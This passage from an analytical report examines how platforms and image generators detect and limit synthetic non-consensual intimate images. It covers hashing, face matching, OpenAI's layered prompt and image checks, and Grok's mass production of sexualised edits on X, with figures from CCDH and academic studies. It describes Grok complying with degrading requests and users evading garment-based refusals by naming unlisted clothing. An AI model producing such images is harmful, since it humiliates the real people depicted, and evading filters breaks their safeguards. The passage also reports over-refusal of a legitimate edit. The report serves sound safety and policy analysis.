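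Some of Kazempourradi and colleagues' results suggest what would happen with AI-made variations, although they did not test pictures of people. PDQ almost never matched when they looked up 1,000 different photographs of products already pictured in the database, which is the closest parallel to a newly generated scene of the same person. When they looked up recoloured or remounted versions of a stored photograph, PDQ matched 31 of 216 (14%), while one of the learned methods matched 139.

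Pictures edited only in part were easier to trace to their originals. The researchers made 6,000 edited pictures from 500 photographs by changing between 1% and 25% of the area, in some cases using AI to fill in the region. PDQ ranked the right original first for 75% of them, though not all of these would have been close enough to count as a match. Several undressed versions of a single holiday photograph share its background and framing, so a fingerprint of one might match some of the others.

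But for the same reason, the hash might also match the innocent holiday photograph, which the victim may have posted on her own account. An automatic system would then take down her photograph because of the abuse against her. A face swap carries a similar risk, since its hash might match the original pornographic picture or a swap of another woman's face onto the same body. A human reviewer could tell these cases apart if the platform showed them the image the hash was meant to match. But when the hash is made on the victim's own device, the platform does not have that image.

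Most of the files that Cui and colleagues collected were generated scenes, and a victim would probably need a new fingerprint for each scene.

### Looking for faces

To catch a new picture, a platform has to recognise something other than the picture itself, and the obvious candidate is the victim's face. Face recognition software turns a face into a list of numbers that stays fairly similar when the pose or lighting changes. A person could register their face once, and the platform could compare it with the faces in new uploads, including pictures made after the registration.

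*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that existing guidance on illegal intimate images does not specify how closely a generated face must resemble a real person's, or whether software must reach the same decisions as a human investigator. It also cites research in which people's judgements of identity differed from computed similarity, although that research did not use images from modern AI. A generator may reproduce a face only partly, or the picture may hide it. Friends might still recognise the person shown from a tattoo, a bedroom or the caption, but a face matcher cannot use any of these.

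False matches also increase with the number of people who register. Suppose 10,000 people register and the software confuses two strangers once in a million comparisons. A billion uploads with one face each would then produce ten million false matches, compared with a thousand in the hashing example. The numbers are invented, but they show why a platform could not act on face matches alone.

The loss of privacy is also large. Victims have to hand over biometric data, which they cannot change if someone steals it, and the platform has to scan everyone else's faces to find theirs. That may be reasonable for someone whose abuser keeps producing new pictures, but it is harder to justify as a default for every user. A platform would also need to make sure that people register only their own faces, or stalkers could use the system to search for people.

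### Looking for sexual content

A classifier that recognises nudity needs no photograph of the victim and can flag a picture the first time it appears. But since it cannot detect a lack of consent, it would flag much of the content on a site that allows adult material. It would also make the kinds of error seen in the concept erasure tests, such as mistaking armour for nudity or letting swimwear pass.

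Consent makes no difference for child sexual abuse material, on which Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced stricter rules in November 2026. Classifying such material correctly therefore comes much closer to deciding what to do with it than classifying a picture of an adult does. A hash match also comes closer to a decision than detecting a face or nudity does, because a picture's fingerprint normally enters the database only when somebody objects to that picture.

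Classifiers may be more useful for checking matches than for searching every upload. Ofcom's draft guidance allows platforms to use automated technology to determine whether a picture that matches an unverified hash is intimate. If a classifier passed 95% of the 450 true matches in the earlier example and rejected 90% of the 1,000 false ones, about 428 true and 100 false matches would remain, and the share of correct matches would rise from 31% to 81%. This gain depends on most of the false matches being non-intimate pictures. On a pornographic site, where the false matches are also nude, the classifier would reject few of them.

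It could likewise reduce the ten million false face matches. If 1% of uploads are sexual and the face matcher's errors are spread evenly across all uploads, checking only sexual pictures would leave 100,000 false matches. That is still far more than hashing produces, but a platform could reduce the number further by offering the search only to people who have already reported an image. Under Ofcom's draft rules, a platform that learns of an abusive image missing from its databases should take reasonable steps to have a hash added. Once a reviewer confirmed a face match, the platform could therefore have the new picture's hash added before the victim had seen the picture.

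## Refusals in hosted image generators and the Grok episode

A hosted service can check a request before generating an image and check the result before showing it to the user, while hash matching can't begin until someone reports an image. Companies often describe such checks in a system card, which documents a model's tests and safeguards. Two recent examples from OpenAI are the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September).

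### From usage rules to account bans

Providers start with usage rules. OpenAI's rules forbid sexual deepfakes of real people. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has a policy on non-consensual intimate content, and its *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* tells users how to report a chat or picture that breaks the policy. Rules alone do not prevent misuse, but they determine what later checks screen for and give the company grounds to close an account.

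A program reads the text of each request and refuses it if it seems to break the rules. OpenAI used text classifiers for this in version 2.0 and uses a large language model in version 2.5. Refusing at this stage avoids the computation needed to generate a picture. But the text may look harmless on its own. Whether a request for a different outfit is harmful depends on who is in the photograph and what the outfit is.

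The developer can also train the generator itself to decline a bad request or to draw something acceptable instead, which OpenAI calls a safe completion. Unlike concept erasure, this training does not try to remove the model's ability to draw the unwanted content.

A separate monitoring model checks any photograph the user uploads, and generation stops if the photograph breaks the rules. For version 2.5, OpenAI also describes analysing the photograph and the prompt together to catch malicious edits. This is probably the most useful check against synthetic intimate images, because an ordinary portrait and an ordinary-sounding request can together produce an abusive edit.

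The monitor then examines the finished picture before the user gets it. This step does not depend on how the user worded the request, so it can catch what earlier checks missed.

The last measure is to ban accounts. OpenAI says it suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse, although it describes this in connection with biological risks. A ban policy has to allow for harmless requests that the filters wrongly refuse. For example, someone might request 1,000 harmless pictures a year from a service that closes accounts after five refusals. If the filters wrongly refuse one harmless request in 1,000, this person has a 0.4% chance of losing the account within the year. If they wrongly refuse one in 100, the chance is 97%. A provider whose filters had the higher error rate would need people to review accounts before closing them.

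### How much the layers catch

To test version 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures of every kind, including violent and political ones. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to determine whether it broke the rules. OpenAI then worked out which of the forbidden pictures its checks would have stopped in the instant mode and in a thinking mode. In the thinking mode, the model reasons before it draws and has been trained in safe completions.

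| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Share of these that the prompt check caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share that the image check caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share that at least one check caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Forbidden pictures that both checks missed | 27 | 58 |
| Missed pictures as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

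The thinking mode drew forbidden pictures less than a third as often, but forbidden pictures that got past the checks made up almost the same share of all its pictures. Its training probably removed mostly the obvious cases, which the checks would have caught anyway, and left the difficult ones. So the model's refusals and the checks tend to fail on the same requests, as Littlewood and Strigini would have expected.

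The two checks' failures overlap less. If the failures were independent, 2.9% of the forbidden pictures would get past both checks in instant mode and 12.0% in thinking mode. The actual figures were 3.9% and 12.5%.

OpenAI gives separate results for sexual prompts for version 2.5. One of the two new models returned a forbidden picture for 0.52% of these prompts and the other for 1.04%, compared with 2.07% for version 2.0. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference. The percentages match one, two and four failures in 193 prompts, and with one failure in 193, the true rate could be almost 3%.

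With the better of the two models, the filters blocked 89% of sexual prompts and 10% produced a harmless picture, compared with 22% and 77% across all categories. The sexual category may also leave out some synthetic intimate images, since OpenAI counts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a mixed category, where between 1.5% and 1.7% of prompts got through. A bikini picture of a colleague could belong in either category. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now also lists a card for version 2.6.

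Even a low failure rate lets some abuse through on a service as large as OpenAI's. OpenAI says people make more than 3 billion pictures a week with its image models, according to *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing*. If one request in 100,000 sought a synthetic intimate image and 0.52% of those succeeded, the service would produce about 156 such images a week. The one-in-100,000 share is invented, and OpenAI's prompts are more carefully written than most people's would be. Still, 156 is far fewer than the number of images Grok posted in early January.

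### The same requests to four chatbots

OpenAI's figures cannot show how it compares with its competitors, because each company writes its own test prompts and judges the results by its own rules. Sending the same requests to each service allows a fairer comparison. Nine reporters did this for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), shortly after the social network X announced limits on Grok.

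The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the full results. The six men and three women, in the United States and Britain, uploaded photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. They did not ask for full nudity or sex acts.

| Service | Dates in January 2026 | Requests | Requests that produced a sexualised picture |
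|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 14–16 | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| Grok | 27–28 | 43 | 29 (67%) |
| ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama | Not given | Same or nearly the same requests | 0 |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they said they would use the picture to degrade the person. Of the 24 requests that failed, only seven produced a message that the request was inappropriate. Others produced an error, no answer, or a picture of someone who did not exist, so some of the apparent refusals may have been malfunctions.

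Reuters could not tell whether Grok's lower rate in the second round reflected a change in the system or chance. Even if the true rate had stayed the same, a gap of this size would appear in about one comparison in ten. The other three services produced no pictures, but if each had received all 98 requests, a true success rate of up to about 3% could still have given that result.

The gap between Grok and its competitors is far too large to be due to chance, and it does not reflect an unsolved technical problem. A filter normally has no information about whether the person depicted consented, but in this test the user often stated that the person had not. A simple check of the text could have caught those requests, and three other companies refused them.

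### Harmless requests that services refuse

A service can avoid producing synthetic intimate images by refusing every request with a person in it. A refusal rate therefore means little without the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the service refuses. OpenAI's two cards do not report an over-refusal rate, because the company tested its safeguards with prompts designed to break the rules.

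Xiang and colleagues ran into over-refusal while preparing training pictures for VisualErase, their concept erasure method. In September 2026 they gave a GPT-based image service a photograph of Taylor Swift and asked it to replace her face with an invented person's. The edit would have protected her likeness, but the service blocked the result at the output check. When they described the task as face de-identification, the service blocked the request at the input check because the photograph showed a public figure.

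Xiang and colleagues then had the service draw four scenes from written descriptions alone. The pictures looked good but changed the pose and background, so they could not be used as matched pairs. The team completed the task with an open-weight model on their own machines, where no filter could interrupt them. Over-refusal can push legitimate work towards the tools with the fewest safeguards, though a single failed task does not show how often this happens.

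Different products from one company can also refuse different things. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complains that the API repeatedly blocked pictures as sexual at the output stage, although ChatGPT would produce them. This is one customer's account, and some of the blocks may have been correct.

False refusals could outnumber correct ones, for the same reason that false matches can outnumber true ones in hash matching. With 3 billion pictures a week, wrongly refusing one harmless request in 1,000 would mean about 3 million false refusals. If only 30,000 requests were abusive and all of them were refused, about one refusal in a hundred would be correct. But a false refusal usually annoys the user for a minute, while a false takedown removes something the user has already published. Providers can therefore tolerate more errors in refusals than in takedowns, as long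 as they do not treat each refusal as evidence against the user.

### The difficulty with swimwear

An edit that puts someone in a bikini is harder to judge than one that makes them nude, because people often post pictures of themselves in swimwear, and some want to see how a swimsuit would look on them before buying it. Nudity detectors also don't flag the result.

The wording of a prompt also does little to show whether the person pictured has consented. According to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok is generating sexualized images of real women on X*, the trend on X began with people sexualising their own pictures, and others soon used the same prompts on women who had not agreed.

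Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied requests of this kind on X. All three independently judged whether the user in each of 200 conversations had asked for a synthetic intimate image and whether Grok had produced one. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.73 on the first question and 0.74 on the second. They disagreed about whether a picture was intimate, whether an edit had made it more so, and whether the person was real. A filter trained on people's judgements will give uncertain results in the same cases.

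Users can get around a ban on particular garments by asking for one that the rule does not name. Fontana and colleagues recommend judging whether the edit as a whole sexualises the person, using the original photograph, any reference pictures, the earlier conversation and the result together. This would catch more abuse than a list of garments, but it would still rely on guesswork about consent.

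A provider could also refuse to make anyone in a realistic photograph more exposed, whoever asks. This rule may affect few consenting users. In the 1,526 conversations that Fontana and colleagues counted as abuse, only 57 users (under 4%) presented themselves as the person in the picture, though some of the others may have had permission and some of the 57 may have been lying. The figure also leaves out harmless swimwear edits that the researchers did not count as intimate, so the rule would affect a shop that lets customers try on swimsuits much more than it would affect X.

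The Reuters reporters avoided the kinds of picture that the US Take It Down Act could cover, but Grok's pictures would still have humiliated the people in them. Where the law does not clearly forbid such edits, whether users can make them depends on the company's own rules.

### How Grok's safeguards changed

xAI had promoted permissiveness before the scandal. In August 2025 it gave its image and video generator a "Spicy" mode for sexual content, and PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) described a product that celebrated its lack of guardrails. There seemed to be some extra restrictions on pictures of real people.

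On 29 December 2025 X launched a feature that let users alter real photographs by asking Grok's public account, which replies in the same thread. Grok typically refused to make nude pictures but would put people in revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. On 31 December Elon Musk, whose company xAI owns X, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used data from an analytics company to count the pictures that Grok posted. Grok posted 311,762 in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, a fourteenfold increase. These totals include pictures of every kind, not only sexualized ones.

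The three New York Times journalists ran two AI models on 525,000 pictures from 1 to 7 January. One model detected women and the other detected sexual content, and people checked a selection of the results. The journalists estimated that at least 41% of the pictures, or 1.8 million over the nine days, showed sexualised women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million pictures Grok produced over 11 days. It classed 12,995 as sexualised, and 101 of those appeared to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up to all 4.6 million, this gives about 3 million sexualised pictures, including 23,338 that appeared to show children.

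With a sample this large, chance could shift the 65% by less than one percentage point. The figure for children rests on 101 pictures, so chance leaves a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The definition of "sexualized" affects the estimates more than chance does. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH counted photorealistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as well as those in sexual positions. CCDH did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, so it could not tell which pictures were edits, which had been sexual from the start, or who had consented, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

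The journalists' estimate of 41% and CCDH's estimate of 65% agree more closely than they appear to, because the journalists' figure counts only sexualised pictures of women. CCDH estimated that there were almost 2 million of these, or about 43% of all the pictures.

On 9 January (8 January according to the journalists), X responded by letting only paying subscribers make pictures through the Grok account. This meant fewer people could make abusive pictures, but it did not change what they could ask for. On 14 January X announced a refusal rule, saying it had stopped the account from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that this applied to subscribers too.

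Conger and colleagues report that the number of pictures fell sharply after the first step. After the second step, Grok mostly stopped answering bikini requests but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could keep making sexual pictures in private.

On 15 January, 29% of the pictures in CCDH's sample of sexualised images of children that Grok had already posted (about 29 of 101) were still on X, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. Nobody outside the company can say how many of the rest X removed and how many were deleted by users.

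The fourteenfold rise does not measure the effect of weak safeguards alone, because the new feature, Musk's post and the news coverage all came within days of one another. Some of the fall may likewise have come from boredom or fear of prosecution. But the speed of the fall after X imposed a paywall suggests that many users were not determined enough to pay for a subscription.

### What Grok still produced in February and March

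Fontana and colleagues measured what Grok still produced after both limits. From 19 February to 27 March 2026, they used ten accounts to visit the page of Grok's public replies at random times each day and save the latest conversations. They collected about 2 million conversations, of which 51,477 contained a picture from Grok. In 1,436 of these, the pictures were no longer available by the time of the analysis, which left 50,041 conversations.

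An AI model that processes both text and images flagged 2,643 of these conversations as abusive. One researcher reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526 in which the user had explicitly asked for a synthetic intimate image and Grok had made it. These are 3.05% of the conversations with pictures, or 2.94% excluding the 57 users who presented themselves as the person depicted.

The range of 2.94% to 3.05% covers only that question about the 57 users, so the true uncertainty is wider. The model caught more than 98% of the cases in a test set of 200 conversations, so the researchers think it missed few. But the model had already marked half of those conversations, which makes missed cases look rarer than they are. The reported percentages correspond to one missed case on each of the two questions. One missed case per 100 unmarked conversations would mean about 470 in the full collection, enough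 to raise the rate to about 4%. A single case is too little to base an estimate on, but the true rate could easily be a percentage point higher.

Abusive conversations appeared throughout the five weeks. On most days they made up a low single-digit percentage of the total, with a peak slightly above 6%. Overlapping categories show what users wanted:

- 60.4% of the abusive conversations involved making the person's clothes more revealing.
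- 54.1% involved a sexualised outfit.
- 42.2% involved removing clothes or increasing nudity.
- 5.2% involved swimwear.

Swimwear is low on this list, although bikinis had dominated the news in January. X's rule named bikinis, and it may have stopped those edits while letting many others through. The leotards that New York Times journalists found would fit this explanation, but no comparable breakdown exists for the weeks before the rule.

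About 81% of the people depicted looked feminine, and 86% of the conversations had only one target. The model classed 22.7% of the targets as private individuals, 25.1% as content creators and 23.9% as celebrities. It matched people's labels for gender presentation in 99.5% of a test sample, but it got the person's public role right only 52% of the time, often confusing private individuals with content creators. Fontana and colleagues regard their figure for private individuals as conservative, but with so many errors it is only a rough estimate. It does show that people with no public profile were among the targets.

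### Why 65% and 3% do not show a twentyfold fall

CCDH's 65% comes from before the limits took full effect, and Fontana and colleagues' 3% comes from afterwards. The two studies measured different things, so comparing the figures does not show that the limits prevented about 95% of the abuse.

| | CCDH | Fontana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 11 days from 29 December | 19 February to 27 March |
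| Unit | Pictures | Conversations in which Grok made a picture |
| What counted | A photorealistic person in a sexual pose, underwear, swimwear or similar | An explicit request for an intimate picture of a real person, which Grok fulfilled |
| Were the prompts examined? | No | Yes |
| Sample | 20,000 random pictures out of 4.6 million | 50,041 conversations from repeated visits to a page of recent replies |
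| Result | 65% | 2.94–3.05% |

Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. CCDH would count a picture of an invented woman in a swimsuit, or a mild edit of a photograph that already showed someone in a bikini, but Fontana and colleagues would not. CCDH's figure is therefore an upper limit on the share of synthetic intimate images in its sample, and the true share may be well below it.

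Deletions explain much less, since the later rate would be 5.8% even if all 1,436 conversations with missing pictures had been abusive. Pictures that disappeared before the researchers' accounts visited the page could raise the rate further, but the accounts collected recent replies, so there was little time for this.

Private use could matter more. Neither study covers pictures made in Grok's app or on its website, where the January limits did not apply. Users refused by the public account could try again in the app, and the public rate would then fall even though the abuse had only moved. Only X and xAI have the records to measure this displacement.

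A share also doesn't show the total number of abusive pictures. If people made far fewer pictures with Grok in March, 3% could mean very few abusive ones. Neither figure is a refusal rate, since both studies started from pictures that Grok had made. Calculating a refusal rate would require knowing how many requests failed.

The Independent reported in February that the public account was no longer producing as many sexualised pictures, and the visible number almost certainly did fall a great deal. A better estimate of the fall would need to use the same definition for both periods. Someone with an archive of the January posts and their prompts could apply Fontana and colleagues' method to it.

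Independent researchers have had trouble getting such data. X declined Fontana and colleagues' request for official access in late 2025, so they collected public posts in a way that probably broke the platform's rules. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X had also refused AlgorithmWatch, which was studying the promotion of nudify apps on the platform.

### Where the case stands in December 2026

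In June, International Business Times UK reported that explicit AI-generated pictures were still on xAI's Grok platform after the January limits (*Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026).

Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January and three days later called the company's new measures "a welcome development" (Ofcom, 2026). In February, Ofcom explained that Britain's Online Safety Act is limited in how it applies to AI chatbots (Ofcom, 2026). According to Digital Policy Alert, the regulator narrowed the case on 14 October to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still lists the case as open.

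The European Commission announced its own investigation on 26 January. It had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) wrote about the case in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. A European ban on nudification tools took effect that week. EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services pose. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

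Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. A team of that size could hardly have built and tested the layers that OpenAI describes. Vergnolle argues that enforcing existing rules may do more good than adding new ones. The Grok case supports that view, since X already had a duty to assess risks when it released the editing feature.

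### Making and posting in one step

Before Grok, someone who wanted to publish a synthetic intimate image had to find a tool, get a photograph of the target, make the picture in private and post it somewhere else. As Fontana and colleagues point out, X combined these steps. The photograph was often already on the platform, and the tool posted its output publicly in the same thread. Nobody had to look for a nudify app, pay its operator or upload anything to a suspicious website.

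This led to abuse on a larger scale than dedicated sites had reached. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women in nine days. The totals are not equivalent because most of the forum's videos were probably more explicit than a bikini picture and took more work to make. The Grok total also does not measure how many women were depicted.

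Nudify apps were not hard to find at the time, judging by ISD's count from two months later. Yet many people on X seem to have made such images only once the tool was in front of them, cost nothing extra and had become a public joke. These are the users a refusal is most likely to stop for good, so the share of refused users who go elsewhere (d in the earlier formula) would be low for them. If d were 0.1 instead of 0.4, a service that refused 90% of requests would prevent 81% of the images people would otherwise make on it, up from 54%. No study followed individual users after the limits were introduced, so the true value of d is unknown.

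Merging the generator with the platform also makes the company better able to stop abuse than either business would be alone. X can compare the original photograph with the edit before anything becomes public, the stage at which Fontana and colleagues want the main check. After a victim's report, it can find the request and the account behind it, and could look for other pictures of the same woman from that account. A platform that receives an upload from an unknown tool can do much less.

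Account bans could help too, because a few users made a large share of the abusive pictures. Of the 19,998 people in Fontana and colleagues' data who had Grok make a picture, 839 were responsible for the 1,526 abusive cases, and nine of them accounted for 309. If X had closed each account after its first abusive picture, it would have prevented 687 cases, or 45%, provided that nobody came back under a new name. The researchers saw only a sample of each user's posts, so the most active users probably made more pictures than the data show, and early bans would have prevented more. If the paywall was working, these users were also paying subscribers and would have had to buy another subscription to return.

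## Audits and records of reporting, hash sharing and takedown

Once a synthetic intimate image is online, the person depicted can report the post to the platform that hosts it, or add the image's hash to a shared list so that several platforms look for copies. The main list for adults is StopNCII, a free service that Meta developed with the British charity SWGfL, which runs it.

### One case through StopNCII

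According to StopNCII's home page, *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*, the service accepts hashes only from the person depicted, so a friend cannot submit one for her. She must be an adult now, have been one at the time of the picture, and appear nude, semi-nude or in a sexual act. She must also have the file. Someone whose former partner leaked a private photograph often has the original, but a woman who finds a synthetic nude of herself on a forum has to save a copy first. Someone whose blackmailer has only described a picture has nothing to submit.

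The rest follows the steps in *How StopNCII.org Works* and the service's *FAQ*:

1. She selects up to 20 pictures or videos on her phone or computer.
2. Software computes a hash of each file on her device. Only the hashes leave it.
3. She gets a case number and a PIN. If she loses them, SWGfL cannot recover them, because it does not keep the details that would identify her.
4. SWGfL sends the hashes to its partner platforms, and later to any new partner.
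5. Each partner compares uploads with the list. If one matches, the platform checks the picture against its own policy and removes it if it breaks the rules.
6. She can look up what has happened, though updates may take three to five days, or withdraw the case. A partner that already knows about the picture may go on blocking it.

Photographs get a PDQ or PhotoDNA hash, but videos get MD5, a cryptographic hash that stops matching once a platform re-encodes the file. The *FAQ* suggests hashing a few screenshots along with the video, since the screenshots may match the video's thumbnail. It also warns that a cropped or filtered picture may need its own hash.

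People who were under 18 in the picture use a separate service called Take It Down, which NCMEC runs. It also computes hashes on the user's device. Because the service is anonymous, NCMEC cannot tell users whether a platform has found a match. NCMEC asks users not to download a picture in order to submit it, and to use the device that took the original. That advice suits a teenager who sent somebody a photograph. If a classmate made the picture with a nudify app, none of the victim's devices took it, and she will probably have to ask NCMEC's reporting line for help.

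### Two million hashes and a small number of matches

In November 2025, four years after its launch, StopNCII held hashes of 2 million images from more than 785,000 cases, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). The number of images had nearly doubled in a year. SWGfL counted 15 partner platforms in the second half of 2025, and that November it announced Bluesky, F2F.com and SafetyKit as the newest partners.

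The service still reaches only a minority of victims. Harlan and colleagues cite American government data indicating that more than 2.3 million adult women have had intimate images, authentic or synthetic, shared without their consent. If every StopNCII case had come from a different American woman, the service would have reached about a third of them. The true share must be much lower, because the service is open to people anywhere in the world, and anyone with more than 20 files or a new picture to add has to open another case. This suggests that f, the share of images that someone finds and fingerprints, is low.

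Less is known about what the hashes achieve. By the end of August 2025, the list held 1.85 million hashes and SWGfL had counted 37,772 confirmed matches, about two for every hundred hashes. Because one hash can match many uploads, the share of hashes that have ever matched anything may be lower than 2%.

That could be good or bad news. Many people use the service because of a threat, and the abuser may never post anything. Other abusers may avoid platforms that they know check hashes. But abusers may also be posting on sites outside the scheme, or posting crops and re-encoded videos that the software misses. A partner platform could estimate how often the software misses such copies by sampling the intimate images that users report and having people check how many are altered versions of something already on the list.

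It is also unclear what counts as a match. Microsoft said that by August 2024 it had acted on 268,899 images in Bing's search results through its arrangement with StopNCII, seven times SWGfL's total for all partners a year later. SWGfL counts pictures that a platform stopped from appearing, so its total probably leaves out search results. None of these totals separates synthetic images from leaked photographs or shows how many people saw a picture before the match. They therefore cannot provide values for m, the share of copies that the software matches, or v, the share of views that come after the fingerprint exists.

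SWGfL also runs the Revenge Porn Helpline, whose staff help victims get images removed. The helpline has removed more than 300,000 images, and the StopNCII home page lists its removal rate as over 90%. That rate does not show how long removals took or how many images reappeared online.

### What the Take It Down Act requires

The American Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including synthetic ones. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, has enforced the Act's rules for platforms since 19 May 2026.

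According to the FTC (2026), a platform must remove a picture and "known identical copies" within 48 hours of a valid request. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, lists the requirements for a valid request: a signature, enough information to find the picture, a short statement that the person believes in good faith that it is non-consensual, and contact details. A platform that breaks the rules faces a penalty of $53,088 per violation.

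The platform only has to make reasonable efforts to find copies, and Orrick notes that it is unclear what those are. The Act does not require hash matching, but Orrick advises platforms to consider it, including perceptual hashing, as a way of complying with the law. A cryptographic hash would be enough to find files that are identical bit for bit. It is less certain whether a copy still counts as identical after a platform has recompressed it. If recompressed copies do not count, the duty to look for copies is weak.

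The duty also begins only when a platform receives a request, and that request does not oblige any other platform to act. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs an American helpline, objects that the Act leaves out sites whose operators mostly choose the content themselves. Harlan and colleagues add that it is unclear what the Act requires of companies whose AI tools make the images but do not host them.

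In the week before the deadline, the FTC wrote to remind 15 large companies of the duty. Orrick reports that on 20 May the FTC warned a dozen others, which it did not name, that they appeared to be breaking the law, and that federal prosecutors in New York announced two arrests under the law's criminal part. In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how to complain about a platform that misses the 48-hour deadline. In early December there was still no sign of a public FTC case against a platform.

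In the week up to the deadline, Indicator's reporters checked 16 apps and platforms three times for *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*. They found some way to report a synthetic intimate image on all but Apple's App Store. On five of the 16, they found no form for people without an account, though two of those companies said they would offer one from the day of the deadline. Without such a form, a woman who finds her picture on a platform she has never used may have to join it to get help. Indicator also cites a student's review which found that advertisements for paid removal services could push the free forms down in search results.

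None of this shows how many images come down in time. As Harlan and colleagues point out, the Act does not require platforms to publish figures on intimate images. Complaints to the FTC will record some failures, but not those that no one complained about.

### Ofcom's codes and the first deadline

British rules go further on copies, because Ofcom expects platforms to use hash matching or something equally effective. In its May statement, Ofcom said it wants them to use a hash database "equivalent to or better than" StopNCII. A platform can therefore comply without joining StopNCII, but not by checking uploads against a short list of its own.

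Ofcom opened an enforcement programme on 9 September, three weeks before the 30 September deadline, and can fine a company up to 10% of its global annual revenue. No penalty or finding under the programme was publicly known by early December. Parliament has separately required removal within 48 hours of a report, and Ofcom planned to consult by the end of the year on how to add this requirement to its codes.

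Taking part in StopNCII requires little work from a company of any size. The chief executive of OnlyFans told a parliamentary committee in 2024 that connecting to it had taken about 80 hours of engineering and that maintenance took four or five hours a month. Reviewing matches takes additional time, but only about a day per billion uploads, based on the earlier estimate of 1,450 matches.

Ofcom has also partnered with SWGfL on intimate images, and the two will share evidence about what works. SWGfL knows the subject better than almost anyone, but it also runs the hash database that Ofcom recommends. An outside test of the matching, using harmless pictures whose hashes are in the database, would be more convincing than an assurance from either organisation.

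### Fifty test images on X

Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on reporting before the new laws applied. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, they compared two ways of getting a nude image removed from X, the platform's own form for non-consensual nudity and a copyright complaint under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law that obliges platforms to remove infringing material promptly.

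The researchers generated pictures of five invented women and ran them through face recognition and reverse image searches to make sure they resembled no real person. Ten new accounts each posted all five, for a total of 50 posts. After more than a week, other accounts in the invented women's names reported 25 of the posts through each form. The two messages were as similar as the forms allowed, and both said the woman did not consent to the posting.

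| | Copyright complaint | Non-consensual nudity report |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Removed within 25 hours | 25 | 0 |
| Removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Accounts suspended, out of 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Average views per post | 7.4 | 9.1 |

X took 20 hours on average to act on the copyright complaints. It removed each woman's pictures within minutes of each other, so the 25 outcomes were not independent, and the experiment is closer to a comparison of five decisions with five others. Still, X removed every image reported for copyright and none of those reported for nudity. Even if the 25 nudity reports had been independent, a true removal rate as high as about 11% could have produced no removals.

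The test has other weaknesses. The copyright complaints went in a week later and contained extra legal language, because X had asked for more detail when the researchers tried a short one. The posts also carried pornographic hashtags on a site that permits consensual pornography, and hardly anyone saw them. A platform that prioritises widely viewed posts might have reviewed them last. But the copyright complaints concerned the same pictures with equally few views, and X dealt with those within about a day. The gap most likely arose because federal law backed the copyright form, while only X's own policy backed the other form.

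Copyright is a poor remedy for synthetic images. The copyright in a photograph belongs to whoever took it, so a woman may have a claim if the abuser started from her selfie, but not if he started from a school portrait. X's complaint form also asks for a full name and street address, and X passed the details of a complaint on to the account that had posted the picture, so someone trying to stop a stalker cannot safely use the form.

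In a trial before the main experiment, Qiwei and colleagues posted copies of the same picture and reported one. X removed only the reported copy, even when the same account had posted both. The Take It Down Act now covers this case, and X has added a reporting option that names the Act. Repeating the experiment would show whether the law has changed the result.

### Thirteen people who reported

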